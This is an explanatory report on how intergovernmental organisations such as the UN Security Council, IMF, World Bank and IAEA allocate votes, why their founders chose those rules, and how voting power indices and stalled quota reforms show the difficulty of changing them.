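# Intergovernmental organisations with state voting: how they are designed, how well they work, and what they suggest for governing advanced AI

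## What is an intergovernmental organisation, and how do states vote in one?

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states set up by agreement. The member governments make its decisions and a permanent staff carries them out. Well-known examples include the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most are much smaller. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) counts any organisation with at least three member states, a permanent staff and a full meeting of members at least once a decade. It lists 334 founded after 1943, and half of those in its data started with fewer than ten members.

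### The parts of an organisation

Each organisation has a founding treaty, which may be called a charter, constitution, statute or articles of agreement. The treaty sets out the organisation's purpose, its organs and the votes each organ needs to act. Members very rarely change their voting system, as Blake and Payton note, so the rules tend to stay in place after the circumstances in which the founders chose them have changed. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that 146 of 264 organisations had a treaty clause on how members may leave.

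The plenary is the organ in which every member sits. At the UN it is the General Assembly, which under Article 9 of the Charter, as the United Nations publishes it, consists of all the members. A plenary of that size is slow and may meet only once a year, so most large organisations also have an executive board of selected members that decides between meetings. On the IMF's board the largest members have a director each, while smaller ones band together to elect a director who casts all their votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (That survey is a rough one. Its author is not a specialist and took much of it from conversations with language models.)

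The secretariat is the permanent staff, who owe loyalty to the organisation rather than to their home governments. They prepare meetings and draft the budget, and in some bodies they also lend money or carry out inspections. Many organisations depart from this pattern. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), the manual for a dataset of 76 organisations, records that in 2010 ten had a single organ as both plenary and executive, and twenty-seven had no independent body to settle disputes.

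Intergovernmental organisations are funded in several ways. Assessed contributions are dues that members owe under the treaty on a fixed scale. Article 17 of the UN Charter (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt, 1973) gives the General Assembly the power to approve the budget and divide the expenses among the members. Voluntary contributions are amounts that donors choose to give in addition, and with earmarked funding the donor also chooses the purpose. Each IMF member instead pays a subscription equal to its "quota", as the original articles in the U.S. Statutes at Large provide, and the quota also determines most of its votes.

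Not every decision is binding. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, which governments can legally ignore, so a large majority for one is weak evidence that anybody will act on it. The Assembly's division of the budget does bind members, as do decisions of the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for war and peace. Many organisations also draft conventions, which take effect only after governments have ratified them. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping, two-thirds of the members must ratify. However, *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) adds that since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed a member's consent unless it objects within a set time.

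### The voting rules

Under unanimity, every member has a veto. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore, adopted this rule so that Australia, the only developed country among its founders, would join.

Consensus looks much the same, except that nobody votes. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010) explains that a consensus exists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if no member present formally objects, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by keeping quiet. Organisations use the word loosely, though. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) points out that the International Renewable Energy Agency can declare a consensus with two members objecting. The chair of the IMF's board looks for a position with enough support to win a vote if anyone called one. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, delegates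 who could not agree had to vote on whether the search for consensus had failed before they could vote on the text itself.

Payton argues that governments which settle matters by consensus still bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind. Each can estimate that result, and a side that expects to lose has little reason to force a vote. She wrote in 2010 that roughly three-quarters of General Assembly resolutions passed without a vote.

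A simple majority is more than half the votes cast, with one vote per state. The IMO's plenary uses it for regulations, conventions and the budget. A supermajority is any higher share. For example, the UN General Assembly needs two-thirds of the members present and voting to decide questions that Article 18 of the UN Charter classes as important.

Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. At the IMF, each member has the same number of basic votes, plus additional votes that rise with its quota, which broadly follows the size of its economy. Under the amended text reproduced by the Parliament of Australia, basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of the total.

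A treaty can give a state a veto explicitly. Under the amended Article 27 of the UN Charter (United Nations, 2021), the Security Council needs nine votes for any decision of substance, including those of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A state can also have a veto because it holds enough votes to prevent the required majority. Under the IMF's articles (Department of Justice Canada), a change in quotas takes 85 per cent of the total voting power, so a member with more than 15 per cent can block it alone. Only the United States has that many votes. The original threshold was four-fifths, so a member would have needed more than 20 per cent to block a change alone.

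Most organisations use one voting rule for ordinary business and a stricter, special rule for decisions about money, membership or amending their treaty. The special rules below for the UN and the IMF come from the UN Charter, the IMF list of special majorities and the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Those for the other five bodies come from Forethought. Membership numbers are approximate, except for the Security Council and NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance.

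| Body | Members | Votes | Normal rule | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 190 | One each | Simple majority | Two-thirds on important questions |
| UN Security Council | 15 | One each, with five vetoes | Nine votes and no veto | Any nine votes on procedure |
| IMF | 190 | Weighted by quota | Majority of votes cast | 70 or 85 per cent for listed decisions; amendments also need three-fifths of members |
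| World Bank (main lending arm) | 190 | Weighted by capital held | Majority of votes cast | 75 per cent for new capital, 85 per cent for amendments |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 190 | One each | Simple majority | Two-thirds for amendments and other important decisions |
| IAEA (plenary) | 180 | One each | Simple majority | Two-thirds for finance, amendments and suspension |
| WTO | 165 | One each | Consensus, with a majority vote in reserve | Two-thirds for new members, three-quarters for waivers |
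| NATO | 32 | Equal | Consensus | None |

This variety took about a century to develop. Diplomats once held that imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty, so the earliest organisations required unanimity. The technical unions of the nineteenth century, such as those for international post, found that impractical and turned to majority voting. Their powers were narrow, and according to Forethought, which draws on older legal scholarship, the experts who ran them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. After the First World War, the League of Nations kept unanimity for most questions, the International Labour Organization adopted majority rule, and organisations that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight votes by imports and exports. The founders of the post-war bodies drew on all of these methods in 1944 and 1945. They gave the IMF and the World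 Bank weighted votes and used majority voting in most of the UN. The Security Council followed a procedure that, according to a United Nations history, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin had agreed at Yalta.

### Which organisations use which rule

Blake and Payton traced the voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80 per cent of the total. For each, they recorded the highest organ's original rule for ordinary decisions of substance. About 45 per cent of the organisations were "majoritarian", meaning that members have equal votes and no one has a veto. Another 35 per cent required "unanimity", meaning that members have equal votes and everyone has a veto. The remaining 20 per cent were "weighted", which covers any system that gives some members more voting power than others. Daßler and colleagues dropped a few bodies from the dataset and added seven newer ones,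 and they counted 122 majoritarian, 94 unanimous and 48 weighted organisations.

Giving each organisation a single label hides some differences. A simple majority and a two-thirds rule fall into the same class, and the WTO counts as majoritarian although its members hardly ever vote. The patterns are still strong. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, a bank or fund is 76 percentage points more likely to have weighted voting than an otherwise similar body, and a commodity organisation is 30 points more likely. Having a major power among the founders raises the chance of weighted voting by eight points. Security organisations are 48 points more likely to require unanimity. For a body with none of these features, the chance of unanimity depends mostly on the number of founding members. It is about one half with five, a quarter with fifteen, and close to zero above forty. How democratic the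 founders were made no detectable difference.

Their explanation is that states give extra votes to members the organisation cannot do without, keep the veto where their core interests are at stake, and give it up when so many members hold one that nothing would pass.

Gould objects that Blake and Payton's coding treats consensus as unanimity. In a conference draft, she codes 219 organisations herself and separates the two. Consensus is the primary rule in 27 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60 per cent of those founded between 1990 and 2012, while unanimity remains the rarest rule. Blake and Payton find that unanimity has become more common over time. On Gould's figures, the increase is in consensus, where states do not vote. She attributes this to democratic politicians who prefer to bargain out of their voters' sight. Blake and Payton's result for banks also holds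 in her data, where over 70 per cent of banks use weighted majorities.

### Pooling and delegation

Voting rules cover how governments decide together, but not how much authority they give the staff. Hooghe and Marks therefore distinguish pooling from delegation. Pooling is joint decision-making among member states, and there is more of it when a majority can decide, when decisions are binding, and when they take effect without each country having to ratify them. A state that pools authority risks being outvoted. Delegation is a conditional grant of authority to an independent body, usually the secretariat, which may then set the agenda or draft the budget, with the risk that the staff pursue their own goals.

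Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling for 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (0.02). The IMO is in the top tenth for pooling because simple majorities decide so much of its business, yet its staff of about 300 do little beyond secretarial work for committees of governments. The Andean Community, a common market in South America, delegates much but pools little. Its secretariat is the sole executive body, drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take member states to the Andean Court, but governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. Across the sample, organisations with many members tend to delegate and pool more. Those with a broad range of tasks delegate more but pool less, presumably because a government cannot foresee which decisions will cause it trouble at home. The scores measure formal rules, so a secretariat with few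 powers on paper may still have influence in practice.

### What "effective" can mean

Blake and Payton say founders want four things from a voting rule: control over outcomes, the membership of the states that matter, compliance, and the ability to respond quickly. No rule provides all four. Unanimity lets each member block decisions it opposes and makes compliance likely, but it is slow. Majority voting is quicker, but outvoted states may not comply, and states that expect to be outvoted may never join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but gives weak ones less reason to comply.

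People may also mean different things when they call an organisation effective. They may mean that it produces decisions, such as resolutions, loans or inspections. They may mean that members comply with those decisions, or that the underlying problem has shrunk, with fewer wars or less disease than there would otherwise have been. Or they may mean only that it has survived. An organisation can meet one of these standards and fail the others. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has existed since 1985, but Hooghe and Marks give it zero for both pooling and delegation, and cite an observer who found that its secretariat barely performed even the modest role in its charter.

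Most people care about whether an organisation changes the problem it was set up to address, but this is the hardest result to measure because of the selection effect. States choose which organisations to join, and organisations choose where to act. The IMF lends to countries in crisis, so comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would make its loans look harmful even if they helped. Similarly, a treaty that attracts only peaceful states will look like a cause of peace even if it has no effect.

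Compliance is easier to observe but has the same problem. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their agreements and that lapses come mainly from unclear rules or a lack of means, so punishment matters little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only show that the agreements require little. If a treaty caps a member's emissions of a pollutant at 100 tonnes and the member would have emitted 90 anyway, it complies fully without changing its behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call an agreement deep to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so deterring them takes heavier punishment. A good record under shallow agreements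 without enforcement is therefore poor evidence that deep agreements don't need enforcement.

The argument does not show that any particular agreement is shallow, because that requires an estimate of what the members would have done without it, which a compliance rate does not provide. The argument is still relevant to the case for unanimity. Blake and Payton expect good compliance under unanimity because a state can veto anything it would not have carried out, but they accept that the same veto pushes members towards the lowest common denominator.

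## Why did the founders of 1944 to 1957 give different bodies different voting rules?

A strict voting rule protects a government from being outvoted on matters important to it, but makes every decision harder to reach. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) treat the choice of rule as a balance between "exploitation costs", which are what states lose when others outvote them, and "decision costs", which are the time and concessions it takes to assemble enough votes. In a body of thirty equal members, a simple majority needs sixteen votes and can leave up to fourteen members outvoted. A two-thirds rule needs twenty votes and leaves at most ten outvoted. Unanimity leaves none, but lets any single member hold out for a concession.

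The best balance depends on the members. According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes expect looser rules among states with similar interests, where a majority is less likely to want something that hurts the rest. They also expect looser rules among states that give more weight to the future, because they can accept a defeat now in return for victories later. They think richer states give the future more weight, so they predict looser rules in organisations of rich countries. That last prediction looks doubtful, because Forethought's list of bodies that decide by unanimity includes NATO and the OECD, an economic forum of mostly rich countries.

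A government can also limit exploitation by other members without a higher voting threshold. It can ask for extra votes, or it can accept equal votes on condition that the body only makes recommendations.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that governments choose a design to suit the problem they face. They predict how five design features will vary, so their theory covers more than voting.

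| Feature | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Membership | Narrower where cheating is tempting or states are unsure of each other's aims; wider where they disagree over who gains |
| Scope | Wider with many members, tempting cheating or disagreement over who gains |
| Centralisation | Greater with many members, tempting cheating or poor information |
| Control | Less for each member as numbers grow; more for those who contribute more |
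| Flexibility | Greater where the future is uncertain or states disagree over who gains; less with many members |

The prediction about control bears most directly on voting. Koremenos and colleagues compared their predictions only with case studies, not with rival theories, partly because they did not feel competent to make the case for those theories. A voting rule that fits their prediction may therefore also fit the simpler explanation that the strongest states got what they wanted.

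### Bretton Woods: votes by financial stake

Forty-four governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to found the IMF and the World Bank. The United States would supply much of the money that other countries wanted to borrow, because few currencies besides the dollar could buy much abroad. Harry Dexter White's plan for the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes's plan for Britain both tied votes to quotas, so equal voting was never a serious possibility. As a concession to smaller members, each member received 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota. The basic votes came to about 11 per cent of all votes, and the United States held about 28 per cent.

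The size of each quota caused more trouble, because a larger quota gave a country more votes and a larger right to borrow. Raymond Mikesell, the Treasury economist who wrote the quota formula, later recalled that White had told him in advance that it should give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain half that, the Soviet Union slightly less, and China less again. Mikesell then looked for a combination of national income, reserves and trade that gave those results. The final schedule kept the same order, although France objected to ranking below China, and India wanted to rank alongside China.

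At the World Bank, a larger subscription gave a country more votes and more liability but did not entitle it to borrow more. So some governments that had pressed for big quotas at the IMF asked for small subscriptions at the Bank. The Soviet Union raised its subscription from $900 million to $1.2 billion only as the conference was closing, and it joined neither body.

The outcome fits the prediction that control follows contributions, but White had settled the ranking of the great powers before there was a formula to justify it. The IMF's articles also gave weaker members some protection by letting any member leave at any time. Daßler and colleagues find that exit clauses are more common in organisations with weighted or majority voting than in those that require unanimity, and argue that weak states want these clauses as insurance against later policy changes.

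### Yalta and San Francisco: the great-power veto

The Security Council can order sanctions and military action, so a state outvoted there may lose a great deal. In 1944 American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegates drafted a plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks. The great powers agreed that each of them should have a veto over the use of force, but disagreed about disputes in which one of them was involved. The Soviet delegates, who expected to be in a minority, wanted the veto to apply to those too. The British and Americans wanted the parties to abstain.

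Stalin accepted an American compromise at Yalta in February 1945. The veto would cover all decisions of substance but not procedure, and a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on how to settle it peacefully. He also dropped a demand that all sixteen Soviet republics get General Assembly seats, and in return Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to support seats for two of them, Ukraine and Byelorussia.

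When fifty governments met at San Francisco that spring to finish the Charter, many smaller states attacked this arrangement. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes altogether. The great powers answered that without the veto there would be no organisation, and the amendment failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions. The smaller states won a promise that the Assembly would consider a conference to review the Charter after ten years. The Council's supermajority requirement of seven votes out of eleven was already in the Yalta text, although Forethought credits it to the smaller states.

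Posner and Sykes's trade-off explains why states would want a veto in such a body, but not why only five got one. The Council could bind Belgium or Brazil just as it could bind France. The five got a veto because the organisation could hardly work without the great powers. The League of Nations had tried to keep the peace without the United States, and the delegates at San Francisco did not want to repeat that.

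### The General Assembly: equal votes and weak powers

The founders gave every state one vote in the General Assembly and dropped the League's general requirement of unanimity. The great powers could accept this because most of the Assembly's resolutions would not bind them. The Philippines proposed letting the Assembly make binding rules of international law, subject to the Security Council's approval. The proposal lost by twenty-six votes to one, so even the small states, which would have had most of the votes, did not want it.

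The smaller states wanted a place to discuss what the great powers were doing. Soviet delegates resisted, but the San Francisco conference gave the General Assembly the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. The Assembly's powers were weak, with one large exception. On the budget, a two-thirds majority of states that paid very little could outvote the states that paid most.

This is the clearest case for treating a body's powers as part of its voting rule. The members had little in common, which should have led them to demand strict rules, but they accepted loose ones because losing a vote did them little harm. The arrangements for exit fit Daßler and colleagues' argument less well. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the delegates only recorded an understanding that a state might leave in exceptional circumstances.

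### The trade body that failed and the agreement that survived

The founders also planned an International Trade Organization (ITO) alongside the IMF and the World Bank. Its charter covered employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements as well as trade. Britain and some other governments favoured weighted votes, but poorer countries opposed them. The Havana conference of 1947–48 settled on equal votes and reserved eight of the eighteen seats on the executive board for members of "chief economic importance".

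Fifty-three governments signed the Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization, but it never took effect. Some American business groups disliked it because they wanted to keep tariffs, and others because they thought it allowed too many exceptions to free trade. In December 1950 the Truman administration stopped asking Congress to approve it, and most other governments had been waiting for the United States to approve it first.

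Meanwhile, twenty-three governments had negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva and put them into a General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they applied provisionally from 1948. Because it was meant to be a treaty rather than an organisation, Truman could join under powers that Congress had already given him. Each party had one vote and most decisions needed a simple majority, though in practice the parties seldom voted. A waiver of a party's obligations took two-thirds of the votes cast. Changes to the most basic rules required every party's agreement, and other amendments bound only the parties that accepted them, so a majority could not cut a country's tariffs against its will.

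As Posner and Sykes would expect, GATT's parties could tolerate equal votes because they had kept the important matters out of reach of a majority. The ITO is harder to explain with rational design theory. Koremenos and colleagues predict a wide scope when many states disagree over how to divide gains, because it gives them more to trade. The ITO's wide scope did help the delegates in Havana reach agreement, but it also gave opponents in Washington more to object to, and the theory does not cover ratification by legislatures.

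### The IAEA: equal votes and unequal seats

The IAEA was founded in 1957, after an earlier American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed. Its Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, sets up two decision-making organs, and each government has one vote in any organ where it sits. Some governments almost always sit on one of these organs, the Board, but most do not.

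All member states meet every year in the General Conference. It elects some of the Board's members, admits new states that the Board has recommended and approves the Board's choice of Director General, who heads the staff for a four-year term. The Conference can approve the budget or send it back to the Board with recommendations, but cannot rewrite it. It decides by simple majority, except on finance, amendments and suspensions, which need a two-thirds majority.

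The Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions, and the Director General is under its control. It has 35 members, who reach it by two routes:

- The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions that the ten leave out. At present this produces thirteen designated seats, which last a year.
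- The General Conference elects the other twenty-two for two years. Twenty of these seats go to regions in fixed numbers, and two "floating" seats are open to candidates from several regions.

An elected member cannot stand for the next term, but the Board can designate the same states every year. In 1969 the United States called the designated members "11 de facto permanent members".

The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget. It decides nearly everything else by simple majority, including whether a state has broken its safeguards commitments. It can require two-thirds for other matters, and Forethought lists the election of the Director General as one of them.

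*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct how states arrived at this. An American-led draft of 1955 proposed sixteen seats: five for the main contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five for other leading producers and contributors, and only six filled by election. Israel complained that no major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly. India, which wanted more elected seats, warned of a new colonial situation in which a few industrial countries would run the Board. Belgium, then a main supplier of uranium, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers and that they were entitled to seats.

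In 1956 a working group of twelve states settled on 23 seats for the IAEA's Board of Governors. Ten went to technologically advanced states, two to producers of raw material and one to a supplier of technical assistance, and the other ten were filled by election. The Statute named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal as the producers that would take turns in the two seats. India had suggested eight regions, and the group adopted them almost unchanged.

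Africa and the Middle East formed a single region with one assured elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed a second at the conference that approved the Statute, but the amendment failed. According to South Africa, the vote was tied. Some governments later insisted that the twelve had informally promised the region one of the floating seats. Morocco stood for a floating seat in 1957 and lost.

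The designated seats fit the prediction that those who contribute more get more control. The absence of a veto is more surprising, because Blake and Payton find that security organisations usually require unanimity. One reason for its absence may be that the Statute provided for safeguards only on material and help that came through the agency, or where states asked for them, so a state that feared the Board could avoid its oversight. The Western powers also had little need of a veto while they and their allies could outvote the Board's other members. In 1961 Soviet delegates complained about this "automatic voting majority".

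### Rules that came from bargaining

Both theories explain the broad type of voting rule better than its details. They can explain why lenders got more votes at the IMF and why the Assembly mostly makes recommendations. They are much less able to explain why China outranked France, why the Soviet Union got two extra Assembly seats, or why an atomic energy treaty named Portugal. Forethought, which surveyed many more bodies, likewise found that the rules are often strange and look like the product of particular negotiations.

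The IAEA also shows that a general principle may be of little help. In 1988 a working group looked for a fair way to share out the Board's seats. Mayhew recounts that it examined six measures: the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw material and financial contributions. The group concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. Another group in the 1990s made some progress on the criteria for designated seats but could not agree on how much weight to give each one.

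Posner and Sykes argue that voting rules are unsatisfactory less for political reasons than because nobody had designed a system that was both efficient and fair to minorities. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number: one vote costs one unit and ten votes cost a hundred. Members who care more can buy more influence, but each extra vote costs more than the last. They accept that governments may not adopt it soon. It probably would not have changed much in 1945 either, because Stalin wanted to be able to block the Security Council, and under quadratic voting other members could have outbid him.

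### Why the bargains were hard to change

The founders protected their bargains with amendment rules that usually gave the winners a say over any revision. Amending the UN Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, then ratification by two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto. The Council has grown only once, from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, and the promised review conference has never met.

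From the start, the United States had enough votes at the IMF to block a change in quotas. In the 1970s its share fell towards the one-fifth it needed to do this, and the members raised the majority required for a change, so the United States kept its veto. By then developing countries had a majority in the General Assembly, which in 1974 called for fairer voting at the IMF and the World Bank. But the resolution was only a recommendation, and changing the rules required votes at the IMF and the Bank themselves.

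The IAEA is a good test of how much formal amendment rules matter, because no state there has a veto. An amendment needs approval by two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Mayhew traces four attempts to enlarge the Board under this rule.

| Adopted | Change | In force | Board size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Two more elected seats | 1963 | 25 |
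| 1970 | Nine more seats, with Africa as a separate region | 1973 | 34 |
| 1984 | One more designated seat, for China | 1990 | 35 |
| 1999 | Five more designated and three more elected seats | Not in force | 43 if it takes effect |

The Board recommended a seat for China unanimously and without discussion, and China took it at once. By contrast, African and Asian states had been asking since 1977 for more elected seats. They pointed out that Africa had 25 of the 109 members but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. The United States and others replied that a larger Board would find it harder to reach consensus and would stop functioning as an executive body. Consultations took twenty-two years to produce the 1999 amendment.

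By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, out of the 120 required. The requirement was 96 in 2007 and has risen as new members have joined. Fewer than two states a year have accepted it, so at that pace the remaining 52 acceptances would take more than 25 years, even if no new members joined.

The two-thirds rule is only part of the explanation, since the amendments of 1961 and 1970 met it within three years. The 1999 amendment also requires the Board first to adopt a list that places every member in a region, and the General Conference to confirm it, in both cases by 90 per cent of those voting. Arab states had refused to accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement, and the high threshold gave them a way to block its placement there. No list has the approval of both organs.

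A state that no regional group will admit cannot stand for an elected seat. Kazakhstan was in this position for about thirty years. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat anyway, and after hurried negotiations the Far East group let it in. Mayhew counts twelve states that still belong to no group, and most of them have not accepted the amendment meant to give them one.

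## How much influence does a vote give a state?

A state's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest member can pass a decision with either of the others, but the other two cannot pass one without it. The member with 49 votes therefore has no more influence than the member with one.

### Counting decisive votes

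The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures each member's influence. It is based on the winning coalitions, which are all the sets of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. In the example there are three winning coalitions. The largest member is decisive in all three and each of the other two in one, so their indices are 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

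Under the Security Council's rule of nine votes and no veto, a winning coalition consists of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, if every member votes either for or against. There are 1,024 possible sets of elected members, and 176 of them contain fewer than four, which leaves 848 winning coalitions. A permanent member is decisive in all 848. An elected member is decisive only where exactly three of the other nine elected members are also in favour, and there are 84 ways to choose those three. The total for all fifteen members is:

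5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080

Each permanent member therefore has 848/5,080, or about 16.7 per cent, and each elected member has 84/5,080, or about 1.65 per cent.

Other ways of describing the same rule give very different ratios. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* converts it into weighted votes, with seven for each permanent member, one for each elected member and 39 needed to pass. The Shapley–Shubik index imagines members joining a coalition one at a time in random order, and credits the member whose arrival lets the coalition win. An elected member gets the credit only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected members. That seldom happens, so each elected member's share of the credit is tiny, as Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* shows.

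| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent weighted votes | 7 | 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10 to 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% | about 105 to 1 |

Both indices are calculated from the voting rule, not from real votes, so the choice between them depends on how one assumes coalitions form.

A single figure for voting power also combines a state's power to block a decision with its power to get one passed. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two separately. By his measures, the veto mainly gives a permanent member of the Security Council the power to block. A permanent member can defeat any winning coalition by leaving it, while an elected member can do this to about 10 per cent of them (84 out of 848). But a permanent member that wants the Council to act can turn fewer than 3 per cent of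 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them.

By the same arithmetic, the enlargement of 1965 left each elected member's share of voting power almost unchanged. When the Council had eleven seats and a decision needed seven votes, there were 57 winning coalitions and an elected member was decisive in five of them, which gave it a share of about 1.6 per cent. Smaller states gained because four more of them could sit on the Council at any one time.

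Critics object that the Banzhaf count treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member decided its vote by an independent coin toss. If members voted that way, the Council would adopt fewer than 3 per cent of the drafts put to it. It adopts most drafts that reach a vote, because sponsors consult beforehand and members' positions are related. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made a similar objection in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), arguing that the indices leave out what governments want and who writes the proposal. A government in the middle of the range of opinion is decisive more often than one at the edge, and whoever drafts the text chooses what the others must accept or reject. The Council calculation also treats "for" and "against" as the only choices, although a permanent member can in practice abstain without blocking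 a resolution.

Defenders of the index reply that it deliberately ignores preferences, because voting rules outlast the governments and disputes of any one year. That is a fair reason to use it to compare rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but the index is a weak basis for predicting which states will get their way in a particular organisation.

### Quotas and vetoes at the IMF

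An IMF member has its basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, according to the IMF. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, and its value follows a basket of major currencies. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). About 3,007 of those votes come from its quota and the rest are basic votes, which raise Ethiopia from 0.06 per cent of the quotas to 0.09 per cent of the votes. The IMF's founders fixed the number of basic votes instead of their share of all votes, so that share had fallen to about 2 per cent before a reform agreed in 2008 raised it to today's 5.5 per cent.

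A formula from the same year guides the size of quotas. Forethought describes its four variables, each of which enters as the member's share of the world total:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

In the IMF's quota formula, GDP is 60 per cent output at market exchange rates and 40 per cent output adjusted for local prices. Openness is the sum of payments to and receipts from other countries. Variability measures how much receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent narrows the gap between large and small members, so a country a hundred times the size of another gets a calculated quota about 79 times as large. Governments then negotiate the actual quotas. The *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026) report that members disagree about whether the formula still meets its own criteria and have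 agreed to work on a new one.

In April 2017 the United States had 16.53 per cent of the votes in the IMF, Japan 6.16 per cent and China 6.09 per cent, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). No general change in quotas has taken effect since, and the American share is still about 16.5 per cent, enough to block any decision that needs 85 per cent. Japan and China together have about 12 per cent and would need a partner with another 3 per cent to block such a decision.

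Dennis Leech applied the Banzhaf index to the IMF in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002). He found that the United States' share of the power over ordinary majority decisions was considerably larger than its share of the votes, which was about 17 per cent, because the remaining votes were spread among many members, few of whom could swing a result. Special majorities gave the United States a veto but made it harder for any member, including the United States, to get a decision through.

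### Why the shares have hardly moved

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and shift some of them towards countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico. Key parts of the package amended the IMF's articles, so they could not take effect without American approval. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) noted that the United States had still not given it. Congress approved the reform at the end of 2015 and it took effect the following month. In 2020, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's Statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023), the United States alone blocked quota reform in the next review. (The Bretton Woods Project is a group that campaigns for changes at both institutions.)

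The sixteenth review avoided changing members' shares. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes backed a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota (IMF 2023). The increase still needs the written consent of members with 85 per cent of the quotas, and the United States can block it because it also holds more than 15 per cent of quotas. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF. In April 2026 the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) reported that Congress had yet to approve the American part, and that the seventeenth review could not conclude until it did. The IMF has extended the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026.

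The seventeenth review is supposed to deal with the shares themselves. Emerging and developing economies produce 60 per cent of world output and have 40 per cent of the votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. So far members have agreed only on principles, under which quota shares should better reflect economic size but reform should be gradual, with no "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

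The World Bank has a similar system, with one vote for each share of capital and basic votes that make up 5.55 per cent of the total. The World Bank's *United States* (2026) puts the American share of votes at 16.05 per cent at the main lending arm and 17.00 per cent at the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies. Amendments at both need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them. The United States has 9.56 per cent at the International Development Association (IDA), which helps the poorest countries. Amendments there need four-fifths of the votes, so the United States would need allies to block one.

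The Bank reviews its shareholdings every five years against a formula that gives 80 per cent of the weight to GDP and 20 per cent to contributions to IDA. The latest review, described in the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), found that 45 of the 189 members had smaller shares than the formula implied. China's share is about 6 per cent, less than half its formula share, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. The Bank's directors looked at seventeen simulations of possible changes, including an increase in basic votes to 8 per cent of the total. They found too little support for that increase or for issuing new shares, as in the 2020 review.

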